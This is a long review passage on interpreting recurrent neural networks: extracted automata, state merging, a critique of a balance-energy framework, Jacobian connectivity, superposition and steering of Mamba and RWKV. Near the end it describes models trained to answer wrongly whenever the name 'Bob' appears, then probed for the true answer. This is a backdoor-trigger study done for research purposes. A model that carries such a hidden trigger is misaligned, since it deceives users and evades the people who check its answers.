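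In a network for adding numbers in base 4, the states formed 14 clusters. Eight states would be enough, one for each combination of the four output digits and two carry values, so some combinations had more than one cluster. The number of clusters therefore doesn't measure how much the task requires a network to remember.

The researchers ran two further tests of whether the clusters behave like states. When they added noise to a hidden state, the network returned to the centre of a correct cluster within a few steps. They also tested 20 networks per task on strings of a million symbols, after training on strings of at most 100. On the two languages they report, the networks made no mistakes, while a standard LSTM began to fail at around 300,000 symbols on one and much earlier on the other.

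Without such tests, an automaton may be an artefact of the clustering. If a unit's value falls smoothly from 0.9 to 0.1 over a line of text, k-means with $k = 4$ will cut that range into four "states". The same symbol will then sometimes keep the network in its current cluster and sometimes move it to the next, depending on where in the cluster the network started.

### Centroids learned during training

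Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, avoid clustering after training by building the centroids into the network. At each step, an ordinary recurrent layer computes a vector $u_t$. The network compares it with $k$ centroids $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and replaces it with a mixture of them:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot s_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp(u_t \cdot s_j / \tau)}, \qquad h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i s_i$$

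These centroids are parameters that the network learns along with its weights, not averages of observed states. A lower temperature $\tau$ puts more weight on the centroid whose product with $u_t$ is largest. With two centroids whose products with $u_t$ are 3 and 1, the first gets 88 per cent of the weight at $\tau = 1$ and 99.97 per cent at $\tau = 0.25$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, a network without a separate cell state becomes exactly a finite automaton.

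To extract the automaton, Wang and colleagues count how often each symbol moves the network from one most probable centroid to another, and keep the most frequent transition for each starting centroid and symbol. They tested this on GRUs with 100 units and 50 centroids, trained at $\tau = 1$ on five simple formal languages. In every case they recovered the smallest correct automaton, and the network used only as many centroids as that automaton has states. Providing more centroids than needed did no harm here, whereas k-means with $k = 50$ on ordinary hidden states would usually produce 50 clusters.

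In LSTMs the centroids cover only part of the memory. Wang and colleagues trained one, with peephole connections, to check whether parentheses were balanced. However many centroids they offered, from 2 to 50, it mostly used two, one for "accept" and one for "reject", and it stored the nesting depth in the cell state. An automaton built from the hidden state alone would have two states and could not count parentheses. (A later section covers how these networks compare in accuracy.)

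For text, the researchers labelled each centroid with the words most likely to move the network to it. In a network trained on film reviews, one centroid had "no", "worst", "terrible" and "poorly", and another had "loved", "definitely", "8" and "realistic". A third, with "not", "or", "italian" and "never", is harder to interpret.

### How states merge during training

Oliva and Lago-Fernández used noise to produce discrete states, and Wang and colleagues built them into the network. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) show in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* that discrete states can also emerge without noise or a built-in design. They trained a recurrent network with 100 rectifier units on every binary string of up to ten digits to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. An automaton needs only two states for this task, since each 1 switches the state and each 0 leaves it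 unchanged.

They extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data, giving two strings the same state only if they led to the same hidden vector. At first the automaton had few states, and their outputs were random. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each training string. A tree for all strings of up to ten digits has 2,047 states, including one for the empty string, and has no outputs for longer strings. As the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once every transition led to an existing state, the network could handle strings of any length, and its error also fell to zero on strings of up to 10,000 digits.

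Their explanation is that moving two nearby hidden states together can be the fastest way to reduce the error, if both should lead to the same outputs. In their simplified model, two states merge only if they require the same output after every possible continuation in the training data, and if

$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of continuations, $n$ is the length of the shortest one, and $m$ is the length of the shorter of the two strings. Each step of the untrained network multiplies the distance between states by $G$, which is below 1, and $C$ depends on the design. Smaller starting weights make $G$ smaller and merging easier. Longer strings can merge more easily even though they have fewer continuations. For two strings of equal length, going from two digits to six reduces $N$ from 511 to 31, but with $G = 0.2$ the right-hand side still grows about 38-fold.

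In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every future output, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that states reached by short strings may stay separate even when they are equivalent. A trained network can therefore have several clusters that mean "odd so far" and still answer every string correctly.

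## A 2025 method that combines map, graph and centroids

Studies of recurrent networks often use a unit map, a weight graph or centroids, but rarely all three. Nguyen applied all three to a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU in *Neural Manifolds and Cognitive Consistency* (2025), and concluded that the method makes the networks easier to interpret without reducing their accuracy.

Nguyen's wider aim is to unite an account of memory with Fritz Heider's balance theory of attitudes. The account of memory concerns sharp wave-ripples, brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus during rest and sleep that replay recent experiences and help to store them. Balance theory holds that people feel discomfort when their attitudes conflict and try to make them consistent. Nguyen proposes that the connections between neurons should be consistent in a similar sense, and presents the framework as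 a way to interpret any neural network rather than as a new kind of network.

The framework includes replay only in a simulation of 1,000 place cells, which are neurons that respond to particular locations, and not in the procedure for recurrent networks. In the simulation, the experiences that are most likely in waking are also most likely in sleep, but this is guaranteed by the formula, which squares each experience's waking probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. With waking probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the most common experience rises to 0.66 in sleep and the least common falls to 0.11.

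That procedure has four stages:

1. Nguyen generates 50 vectors that stand for neurons, and k-means sorts them into three groups. Another 50 vectors, 30 for training and 20 for testing, stand for items of knowledge. Each item goes to the nearest neurons.
2. A matrix of connection weights between the neurons, made symmetric, goes through 200 steps of gradient descent that lower its "balance energy".
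3. Recurrent networks learn to classify the items over 100 rounds of training, with the balance energy as an extra penalty.
4. Nguyen tracks the training loss and the accuracy on the test items.

The graph shows the connections in the 95th percentile of weight, and the centroids summarise the three groups.

### A map that training cannot change

If $\psi(K_i)$ is the vector for item $K_i$ and $v_j$ is the vector for neuron $j$, the item belongs to neuron

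$$j^* = \arg\min_j \lVert \psi(K_i) - v_j \rVert$$

Suppose three neurons have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and an item has the vector (0.7, 0.4). The squared distances are 0.65, 0.25 and 3.05, so the item goes to the second neuron.

Nothing in this calculation comes from a trained network. The neuron vectors stay fixed throughout, and Nguyen does not explain how they correspond to the units of the RNN, the LSTM or the GRU. The same vectors would give the same map, groups and centroids for all three networks, and for an untrained one. The centroids are averages of the fixed vectors and do not describe any unit's activity.

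A common test of explanations shows the problem. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it to image classifiers by re-initialising a trained network's layers one after another, from the output back to the input, and comparing the explanations before and after. An explanation that reflects what the network has learned should change more as more layers become random, but Nguyen's map would not change at all.

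The nearest-neuron rule also assigns a neuron to every item, even one that is pure noise, and k-means with k = 3 will divide any 50 distinct points into three groups. The map therefore doesn't support the claim that the method "can effectively map the knowledge to model's neurons".

The rule is reasonable, and it could produce a real unit map if each $v_j$ described what a unit does, such as its average response to each word. Training would then change the vectors, and the map could turn out to be wrong.

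### Whose connections the graph shows

Judging by the description, the graph shows a separate matrix, not the classifiers' recurrent weights. Nguyen starts with an "initial adjacency matrix" for the 50 neurons, optimises it before defining or training the classifiers, and mentions no step that copies weights between the matrix and the classifiers.

Two details fit this reading less well. First, Nguyen reports that the distribution of weights differed between the three designs, although a new random start could also cause this in a separate matrix. Second, the classifiers' training loss includes a balance penalty, which can influence what they learn only if it depends on their own weights rather than only on a separate matrix. But GRUs and LSTMs each have several recurrent matrices, and Nguyen does not specify which of them the penalty would use or how it would combine them.

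Making a recurrent matrix symmetric would also discard information. If unit A excites unit B with a weight of 0.8 and B inhibits A with a weight of −0.8, the two weights average to zero and both connections disappear.

The percentile cutoff keeps about 61 of the 1,225 possible connections between 50 neurons, both before and after training, whichever matrix the graph shows. If those 61 were placed at random, they would form two or three triangles on average, out of 19,600 possible. The method optimises triangles, so its graph leaves out nearly all of what it optimised.

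The result also depends on whether the percentile refers to the weights' absolute values or their signed values, which Nguyen does not state. A signed percentile would normally keep only positive weights, so every triangle in the picture would count as balanced, even if most triangles in the matrix were not.

### Balanced and unbalanced triangles

Heider's 1946 theory deals with three-way relations. If someone likes a colleague but dislikes the colleague's favourite plan, the triangle has two positive relations and one negative one. The product of the signs is negative, so the triangle is unbalanced, and changing any one of the three attitudes would balance it. *Structural Balance via Gradient Flows over Signed Graphs* (Cisneros-Velarde, Friedkin and colleagues, 2019) lists the theory's four rules: a friend of a friend is a friend, an enemy of a friend is an enemy, a friend of an enemy is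 an enemy, and an enemy of an enemy is a friend.

To apply this to neurons, Nguyen treats excitatory connections as friendly and inhibitory ones as hostile. The balance energy of a weight matrix $W$ is

$$E = \sum_{i<j<k} (W_{ij}W_{jk}W_{ki} + 1)^2$$

with one term for each set of three neurons. Nguyen intends balanced triangles to have low energy and unbalanced ones to have high energy. The formula does the opposite:

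| Weights in the triangle | Product | Balanced? | Energy in the paper | Energy with −1 in place of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | yes | 4 | 0 |
| 1, −1, −1 | 1 | yes | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1 | −1 | no | 0 | 4 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | no | 0 | 4 |

Minimising this energy turns balanced triangles into unbalanced ones. For example, a triangle with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 has a product of 0.216 and an energy of 1.48. Gradient descent in small steps shrinks all three weights until the smallest reaches zero. It then makes that weight negative and increases the magnitude of all three, ending near 1.16, 1.09 and −0.79. The energy is now zero, but the triangle is unbalanced because the product is −1.

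The same happens in a whole network. Among networks of 50 neurons whose weights are all 1 or −1, the perfectly balanced ones have the highest possible energy, 78,400, while one whose weights are all −1 has an energy of zero.

Nguyen's faster formula for the energy includes the term $+\tfrac{1}{3}\mathrm{tr}(W^3)$, where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Earlier work on balance uses the opposite sign. *The Energy Landscape of Social Balance* (Marvel, Strogatz and Kleinberg, 2009) defines energy as minus the average product of the signs in a triangle, so energy reaches its minimum of −1 when every triangle is balanced. Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues use $-\mathrm{tr}(X^3)$, where $X$ is the matrix of relations.

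The direction of change is reversed too. Marvel, Kleinberg and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of a Continuous-time Model of Structural Balance*, studied relations that evolve according to

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = X^2$$

so that two people with the same attitude to a third become friendlier. They proved that a random starting network becomes balanced with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows. Each of Nguyen's descent steps subtracts a multiple of $W^2$ where this equation adds $X^2$, and when the weights are small this is the largest part of the step. The error is not a misprint in one equation, because the printed code for the energy and its gradient has the same signs.

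The energy also conflicts with the framework's own learning rule. Under this rule, replaying a pattern of activity adds an amount proportional to $s_i s_j$ to the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are their activities. If one pattern supplies all the weights, the product of the weights around any triangle is proportional to $s_i^2 s_j^2 s_k^2$, which cannot be negative, so replay builds the balanced triangles that the energy penalises.

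Replacing +1 with −1 would fix the formula. Plots of the energy might not have shown the mistake, because reversing the sign of every weight turns one version of the formula into the other. If the starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative, both versions should produce similar falling curves.

Nguyen takes the falling energy as a sign that the model is learning under the proposed constraints, but gradient descent with small enough steps will lower whatever function it minimises. The energy can also fall without any change in the signs. For independent random weights with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the expected total energy is 39,200, and shrinking all the weights almost to zero would halve it.

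### The claim about accuracy

Nguyen concludes that the method "maintains the predictive performance" because the decision boundary, the line between regions that a classifier assigns to different classes, stayed the same. The text contains no accuracy figures, and the remark about the boundary comes from a comparison of the RNN, the LSTM and the GRU. Agreement between these designs does not show how the balance penalty affects performance. That would require comparing the same design with and without the penalty.

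The boundary might stay the same even if the method did nothing useful. If the penalty applies to a separate matrix, the classifiers train as they would without it. The classes may also be very easy to learn. Nguyen does not define them, but if they are the three groups of neurons, the fixed vectors determine the correct boundaries before training, and any accurate classifier should find roughly the same ones.

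The recurrent weights may not affect the network's output on this task. The items are single vectors, and Nguyen does not describe presenting them as sequences. If a network processes each item in one step, starting from the usual hidden state of zero, its recurrent weights are multiplied by zero. Neither penalizing these weights nor replacing them with random numbers would then reduce accuracy.

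With 20 test items, one error changes the accuracy by 5 percentage points. A network that is right 90 per cent of the time would classify all 20 correctly in about one test out of eight, so a perfect score for both versions would not rule out a real loss of accuracy.

### The stated limitations

Nguyen lists four limitations. The model simplifies the brain's activity, for instance by assuming Gaussian noise. The energy includes only triangles, not larger patterns. Nguyen chose the settings, such as the weight given to balance, by trial and error and doesn't fully examine their effect on performance. And the theory assumes symmetric connections, but connections in biological networks commonly have a direction.

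For recurrent networks, the assumption of symmetry is the most serious of the four, because their weights also have a direction. The restriction to triangles matters less than it might seem, because in a network where every pair of units has a connection, all longer cycles are balanced if all the triangles are. The list omits the reversed energy and the fact that the map does not depend on training.

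It is also unclear whether balance is a natural property of neural circuits, as Nguyen suggests. *Structural balance in complex networks* describes the evidence from brain networks as mixed. One study it covers found that balanced triangles lasted longer than unbalanced ones, but such studies link brain regions whose activity rises and falls together, rather than neurons connected by synapses.

### An experiment that could support the method

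A better argument for wanting balance in an artificial network is that it could make the network easier to understand. In *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks*, Wendin, Larsson and Altafini show that a balanced feed-forward network whose activation functions never decrease is monotone, so raising a given input can only push a given output in one direction. The result does not extend directly to an LSTM or a GRU, whose gates multiply signals together.

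Wendin and colleagues also measured balance in the weights of seven trained image classifiers. Their measure, frustration, is the smallest share of total absolute weight that can be left on negative connections by reversing the signs of chosen units. It is zero for a balanced network and about 0.5 for a random one. The trained networks had values of roughly 0.4, lower than versions with shuffled or newly drawn weights. They then changed images in the direction they had identified through the balance analysis, and the outputs shifted together more consistently than in the comparison networks.

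A similar study could test Nguyen's idea on plain recurrent networks, which have only one recurrent matrix. The task should need memory, such as subject–verb agreement across several words. The study would train one set of networks without a balance penalty, one with the corrected penalty on its recurrent weights, and one with the penalty as published. The published version is a good control because it has the same form and strength but pushes towards imbalance. Each set should include networks trained from many random starts and be tested on thousands of sentences.

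The researchers would also need to measure how balanced the networks became, because training might get stuck even with the right formula. Marvel and colleagues found "jammed states", unbalanced patterns of signs in which reversing any single sign does not lower the energy.

They would then build the maps from the units' recorded activity. They would repeat this after replacing the weights with random ones of the same mean and variance, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* did with its models. They would then ablate the units that each map links to a piece of knowledge. The results would support the method if the maps of the networks with the corrected penalty predicted the resulting errors better than the maps of the other two sets, with no loss of accuracy on the task.

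## Knowledge that moves between units or is spread across them

A unit map normally gives each unit one label. This assumes that a piece of knowledge stays in the same unit as the network processes more input, and that few enough units share it for a label to be useful. Either assumption can be false even if every measurement behind the map is correct.

### The information relay score

Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, tested the first assumption by locating stored facts at every step. They divide a layer into a set of units $Y_R$ and the remaining units $Y_0$, and compute

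$$I_R = H(X_{\text{in}};\, X_{\text{out}};\, Y_R \mid Y_0)$$

$I_R$ is the information, in bits, that $Y_R$ shares with both the input and the output and that $Y_0$ does not provide. If the network always reports a stored bit correctly, $I_R$ is how much $Y_R$ reveals about the bit to someone who already knows $Y_0$.

Twelve units can be divided into two sets in 4,096 ways, and each additional unit doubles the number. Hintze and colleagues therefore use a greedy search. It starts with every unit in $Y_R$, tries moving each one to $Y_0$, and makes the move that preserves the most relayed information. It repeats this until one unit is left in $Y_R$, which takes 77 evaluations for 12 units. A unit's score is the drop in $I_R$ when it moves.

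Because the method scores sets, it can detect knowledge that no unit holds alone, as in the earlier example where the subject is plural exactly when two units' values match. Moving the first unit to $Y_0$ loses nothing, since the second still determines whether the subject is plural once the first is known. The second unit then gets credit for the whole bit. If the two units are identical copies, the first to move gets all the credit, because the other adds nothing further. The total is right in both cases, but the method divides it arbitrarily between the units.

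Hintze and colleagues applied the score to plain RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs with 12 units each. In one task, the network received three bits at different steps and had to report them later. In the other, it received images of a moving block and had to report the block's size, brightness and direction. In both tasks, the network went through one to five empty steps before answering. Five versions of the training fixed the length of this delay, and a sixth varied it at random. The researchers trained 20 networks for each combination of design, task and delay, and replaced any that did not reach 98 per cent accuracy.

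In GRUs and LSTMs, each fact settled into a fixed set of units within about three steps. In plain RNNs, each fact kept moving from unit to unit, although much less when the delay had varied in training.

A network with two units shows why the delay could matter. Suppose each unit has a strong weight to the other and none to itself. A bit written into unit 1 moves to unit 2 after one step, returns to unit 1 after two, and keeps alternating. An output layer that reads only unit 2 can recover the bit after three steps but not after two or four. Training with a fixed delay of three steps would not penalise this network, but training with varied delays would.

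Hintze and colleagues suggest that this drift contributes to the weaker performance of plain networks over long delays. But movement can be useful. *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021) describes networks that had to report the orientations of two lines shown one after the other. While a network encoded the second line, the memory of the first moved to a different set of directions in the state, which kept the new input from overwriting it. Movement is also natural when a network must report the input from exactly $k$ steps ago, because it has to distinguish recent inputs from older ones. According to *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), linear networks trained on this task represent the same input differently at each step after it arrives.

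Some of the movement that Hintze and colleagues measured could be an artefact. If several units hold near-copies of a fact, tiny differences determine which one scores highest, so the top score can shift between units even when the information hasn't moved. The researchers checked the scores by setting highly ranked units to zero, which did the most damage to the fact those units relayed. But they did this at the step right after the last input, in networks trained with varied delays, so the check confirms the scores only in the condition where information moved least.

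Most facts were spread over several units in all three designs, and some units carried more than one fact. Hintze and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical unit that stores two bits:

| Value of the unit | Brightness | Size |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | dark | large |
| −0.2 | dark | small |
| 0.2 | bright | small |
| 1.0 | bright | large |

If the four values are equally common, the unit's correlation with brightness is 0.83 and its correlation with size is zero. Someone ranking units by correlation would label it a brightness unit, but a probe given the value and its square could read both bits perfectly.

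### Effective connectivity

Following a fact as it moves requires knowing which connections are effective at each step. The weights cannot show this, because they stay the same after training. Effective connectivity measures how strongly a small change in unit $k$ at one step alters unit $j$ at the next:

$$(J_t)_{jk} = \frac{\partial h_{t,j}}{\partial h_{t-1,k}}$$

The matrix $J_t$ is called the Jacobian. For a plain tanh network it is

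$$J_t = \text{diag}(1-h_t^2)\,U$$

which is the recurrent matrix with row $j$ multiplied by $1-h_{t,j}^2$. A weight of 0.8 has an effective strength of 0.8 when the receiving unit is at 0, of 0.51 when it is at 0.6, and of only 0.08 when it is at 0.95. A graph of the Jacobian can therefore lose all the edges into a unit at one step and regain them later. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive steps gives the effect over a longer interval.

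The Jacobian also solves a problem with graphs of gated networks, where several weights connect each pair of units. In a GRU, ignoring the effects that pass through the gates, it is

$$J_t \approx \text{diag}(z_t) + \text{diag}\big((1-z_t)\odot(1-n_t^2)\big)\,U_n\,\text{diag}(r_t)$$

The full version adds terms for the gates and still has one number per pair of units. The first term helps explain why information stays in the same unit in GRUs. With an update gate of 0.98, a unit carries 98 per cent of any change in its own value to the next time step, while a change in another unit is multiplied by at most 2 per cent of the candidate weight.

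*Spatio-temporal Dynamics of Intrinsic Networks in Functional Magnetic Imaging Data* (2016) had already used the Jacobian of a recurrent network trained on brain scans to measure directed connectivity between components of brain activity. Its graph shows absolute values averaged over time, which hides any change from step to step.

A Jacobian only describes small changes. Suppose unit $j$ is at 0.99 and has a weight of −2 from unit $k$. If $k$ rises from −0.9 to 0.9, the Jacobian predicts that $j$ will fall by about 0.07, but it actually falls by 1.73, to −0.74. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) compares models of a simulated zebrafish brain with the true wiring. To reduce this problem, it averages the Jacobian over 11 states. Averaging suits a comparison with fixed wiring, but it again removes the variation over time.

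### Circuits that change from step to step

The Jacobian does not show whether a task depends on a connection. *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* (2025) therefore combines the Jacobian with ablations limited to a time window. If removing a unit while a stimulus arrives causes errors, but removing it during the following delay does not, the unit matters only for taking in the stimulus.

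The paper first tested the method on two tasks with known mechanisms. One used a ring attractor, a circle of units whose bump of activity can stay still, travel or jump, and the method recovered the circuits behind all three behaviors. In the other, the network inferred the hidden state of a random process, and decoding from the selected circuits was as accurate as decoding from the full network.

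It then examined networks that had to hold a value, switch it on request and follow a context signal. Each unit either excited all the others or inhibited all of them, as biological neurons usually do. Recurrent excitation dominated the circuits that held the memory, while the switching circuits used inhibitory units when the value changed. When the context changed, the memory circuit remained stable and a separate gating circuit reorganised. A static map could have identified the memory units correctly but missed how the gating worked.

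*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* (2026) applied the same approach to networks with anatomical constraints, trained on recordings from the Allen Institute's study of visual behaviour. It found that VIP cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, were involved in processing unexpected stimuli, and that some units contributed only at specific times. On artificial tasks, the paper also found the method more robust than selecting units by correlation.

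### Three features in two units

Even knowledge that stays still may not belong to any single unit. A layer can store more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, which is known as superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of three features at angles of 120 degrees in a plane. Placing the first direction 15 degrees from the axis of unit 1 gives these values:

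| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readout of features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.26 | −0.97 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two values by the feature's direction, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero. This is exact when one feature is active and less accurate with two. With three, the state is the same as if none were active. Superposition is therefore most useful when features are rarely active.

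Both units respond to all three features, but ablation obscures this. Setting unit 1 to zero while feature 1 is active leaves the state at (0, 0.26), which the later layer decodes as mostly feature 2. With the same ablation, features 2 and 3 each still have the highest readout when active. Setting unit 2 to zero causes an error only for feature 3. An ablation map would therefore assign feature 1 to unit 1, feature 3 to unit 2, and feature 2 to neither, although the network stores all three in the same way.

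However, a unit can respond to several features without superposition. In the earlier example of two units with values $a + b$ and $a - b$, both units respond to both features, but Shi and colleagues do not count this as superposition because the features' directions are at right angles.

Even one unit can hold two features if its value is the first minus the second. Suppose each feature is independently 1 in 5 per cent of cases and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can explain only half of the variance in either feature, but a probe that separates positive from negative values can explain about 95 per cent. Shi and colleagues warn that a low score from a linear probe does not show that a feature is absent.

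### Why single units are not arbitrary

Examining single units is arbitrary in a purely linear recurrent network, where features can lie along any direction. Suppose the state follows $h_t = Ah_{t-1} + Bx_t$ and the output is $Ch_t$. For any invertible matrix $P$, replacing $A$, $B$ and $C$ with $PAP^{-1}$, $PB$ and $CP^{-1}$ changes the state to $Ph_t$ and leaves every output the same. A unit that stored one feature can now hold a mixture of all of them, so a description of what each unit stores applies to only one of infinitely many equivalent choices of coordinates.

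Tanh removes this freedom because it acts on each unit separately. Applied to the state (1, 0), it gives (0.76, 0), which a rotation of 45 degrees turns into (0.54, 0.54). Rotating first and then applying tanh gives (0.61, 0.61), so the order matters. The theorem of Albertini and Sontag implies that generally only reordering the units and reversing their signs leave such a network unchanged. The restriction is weak when activity is small, though, because tanh is almost linear near zero.

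Each gate value applies to one unit, so a network can more easily manage two facts in different units if it needs to keep them for different lengths of time. This may be one reason why the number units found by Lakretz and colleagues were so distinct. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* notes that old information fades gradually in linear networks, while nonlinear networks can remove it abruptly by moving it to a region of the state where it no longer has an effect.

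Individual units have a special status in the computation, but this does not guarantee that each will carry only one feature. Training may still spread a feature over many units.

### Fixed points and line attractors

Another approach is to describe the movement of the whole state instead of labelling units. David Sussillo and Omri Barak set out an influential version in 2013. With the input held constant, let $F(h)$ be the state that follows $h$. A fixed point is a state that leads to itself, and the method finds such points by starting from many states and minimising

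$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h) - h\rVert^2$$

Where $q$ is small but not zero, the state changes slowly. Near a fixed point, the network behaves almost linearly, and the eigenvalues of the Jacobian determine what it retains. A deviation along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5 halves at every step. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, it takes 69 steps to halve, and with an eigenvalue above 1, it grows.

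A line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points, which lets a network store a quantity. For example, suppose two linear units each receive half of their own value and half of the other's. The state (0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.2, 0.2) and stays there. An input that adds 0.1 to both units moves the state to (0.3, 0.3), and it stays there too. The average of the two units holds the running total. If a researcher sets unit 1 to zero for one step when the state is (0.2, 0.2), the network settles at (0.1, 0.1), with half the total left. In a larger network, the stored quantity can be spread across hundreds of units.

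To judge a review word by word, a network has to keep a running total of the evidence. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, study how recurrent networks combine evidence over a text, for example to predict a star rating. On this view, a single sentiment unit could be a unit whose axis happens to lie close to the direction in which the total accumulates.

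Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, explain that it is often unclear which fixed point to use for the linear approximation, and that the approximation's errors accumulate over successive steps. They therefore train the network together with a second model that switches between linear approximations.

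The geometry can also change during a task. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) found that the states of networks remembering a sequence of inputs lay on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, which changed shape when the network retrieved the memories. The geometry can change during training too. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, found that the state space reorganised before the error dropped abruptly, so a map of the state space at one stage of training may not describe the next.

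### Lists that a network stores by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that, unlike superposition and line attractors, does not treat a feature as a direction. They trained GRUs of six sizes to read up to nine random symbols, from a set of 30, and then repeat them. The networks repeated between 95 and 100 per cent of the sequences perfectly.

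The researchers tested three explanations of how the final state stores the list. The first was that each position has its own set of directions, and the second was that each pair of neighbouring symbols does. To test these, they replaced the relevant part of one list's state with the same part from another list's and checked whether the GRU then produced the expected mixture. The third was that all positions share the same directions but differ in magnitude. To test it, they subtracted a symbol's vector from the state and added another's, scaled for the position. These are the percentages of cases in which the output was exactly right:

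| Units | Directions for positions | Directions for pairs | Magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The magnitude code works roughly like a decimal number. If symbols are digits, the list 3, 7, 5 becomes 3 × 1 + 7 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.01 = 3.75. The network reads the largest part, outputs 3, removes it from the state and moves on to 7. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the layers have to come off in order. In the 64-unit GRU, a linear probe and a nonlinear one both failed to read the whole list at once, while a probe designed to peel off one symbol at a time was about 98 per cent accurate.

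The gates create this code. In the 64-unit GRU, all the update gates close gradually together, so each new symbol enters every unit with less weight than the one before, and no unit is dedicated to one position. In the 1,024-unit GRU, the gates of different units close sharply at different steps, which freezes some units at the first symbol, others at the second, and so on. A unit map can therefore be accurate for the larger network but not for the smaller one, although the two have the same design and do the same task almost equally well.

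Csordás and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of directions a network can keep apart. By their count, a separate direction for every combination of symbol and position would require about 300, far more than 64 units allow, whereas the magnitude code needs only 30. They found the code only in small networks, and it suits lists that a network recalls in order. It is not known whether the code appears in harder tasks. The magnitude test also succeeded in large networks that had separate directions for each position, so its success alone does not show that a network uses the code.

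### Fillers and roles

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe whole states with a single equation. They treat a list as a set of fillers, such as letters, each paired with a role, such as "first". If $f_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th filler and $r_i$ the vector for its role, the predicted state is

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

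where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other.

In the simplest case, the fillers are A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and the roles are (1, 0) for first and (0, 1) for second. "CA" is then (3, 1), and each unit stands for one position. If $W$ rotates the state by 45 degrees, "CA" becomes (1.41, 2.83) and "AC" becomes (−1.41, 2.83). Neither unit stands for one position any more, but the same equation still describes every list.

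McCoy and colleagues tested the equation on ten GRU networks that had learned to reverse lists of up to six letters. They fitted its vectors to the states at the end of the input, then gave the decoder the equation's output in place of the real state. When each role specified a letter's position from both ends of the list, every network's decoder reversed the whole list correctly at least 99.98 per cent of the time. Positions counted only from the right worked nearly as well, but those counted only from the left worked poorly, as one might expect for reversal. Roles based on neighbouring letters did worse than the two-ended positions, even though there were 729 of them instead of 21, so the two-ended positions did not succeed simply by having more parameters.

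The equation may include information that the network does not store. For example, roles that specify positions from both ends would also fit a network that stores only positions from the left. McCoy and colleagues also had to choose the roles themselves, and they do not explain how the network computes the state.

The magnitude code fits the same equation in principle, since scaling a symbol's vector according to its position is a product of a filler and a role. The role vectors would then point in similar directions and differ mainly in length, which makes the fillers hard to separate without extracting them one at a time, in order. A simple probe may therefore be unable to decode the list even when the equation fits well.

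### Directions in Mamba and RWKV

Much recent work on large recurrent language models also studies directions. Paulo and colleagues tested whether three such methods, developed for transformers, work on Mamba and RWKV. They applied the methods mostly to the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer, rather than to the recurrent state that passes from word to word.

The first method, steering, takes a model's average activity on examples that show a behaviour, subtracts its average activity on examples that do not, and adds the difference to the model's activity. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. It had little effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model. RWKV also responded less than a transformer of similar size, but more consistently.

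Paulo and colleagues then steered the recurrent state directly. A single addition to the state before the answer could make RWKV tell its story in French. Combining this with ordinary steering of the activity had slightly more effect than either method alone, but less than the sum of the two, perhaps because changing the activity already changes the state.

The second method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map for each layer to show which word the model would predict if it stopped there. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer. For the third method, the researchers trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared, and trained probes to find the right answer on easy questions without "Bob". They tested the probes on hard questions with "Bob". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a logistic probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on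 the transformer.

These results show that directions are useful in recurrent language models, but they do not identify which parts of the recurrent memory carry a given fact. Paulo and colleagues did not study circuits.

### Replacing a single memory write

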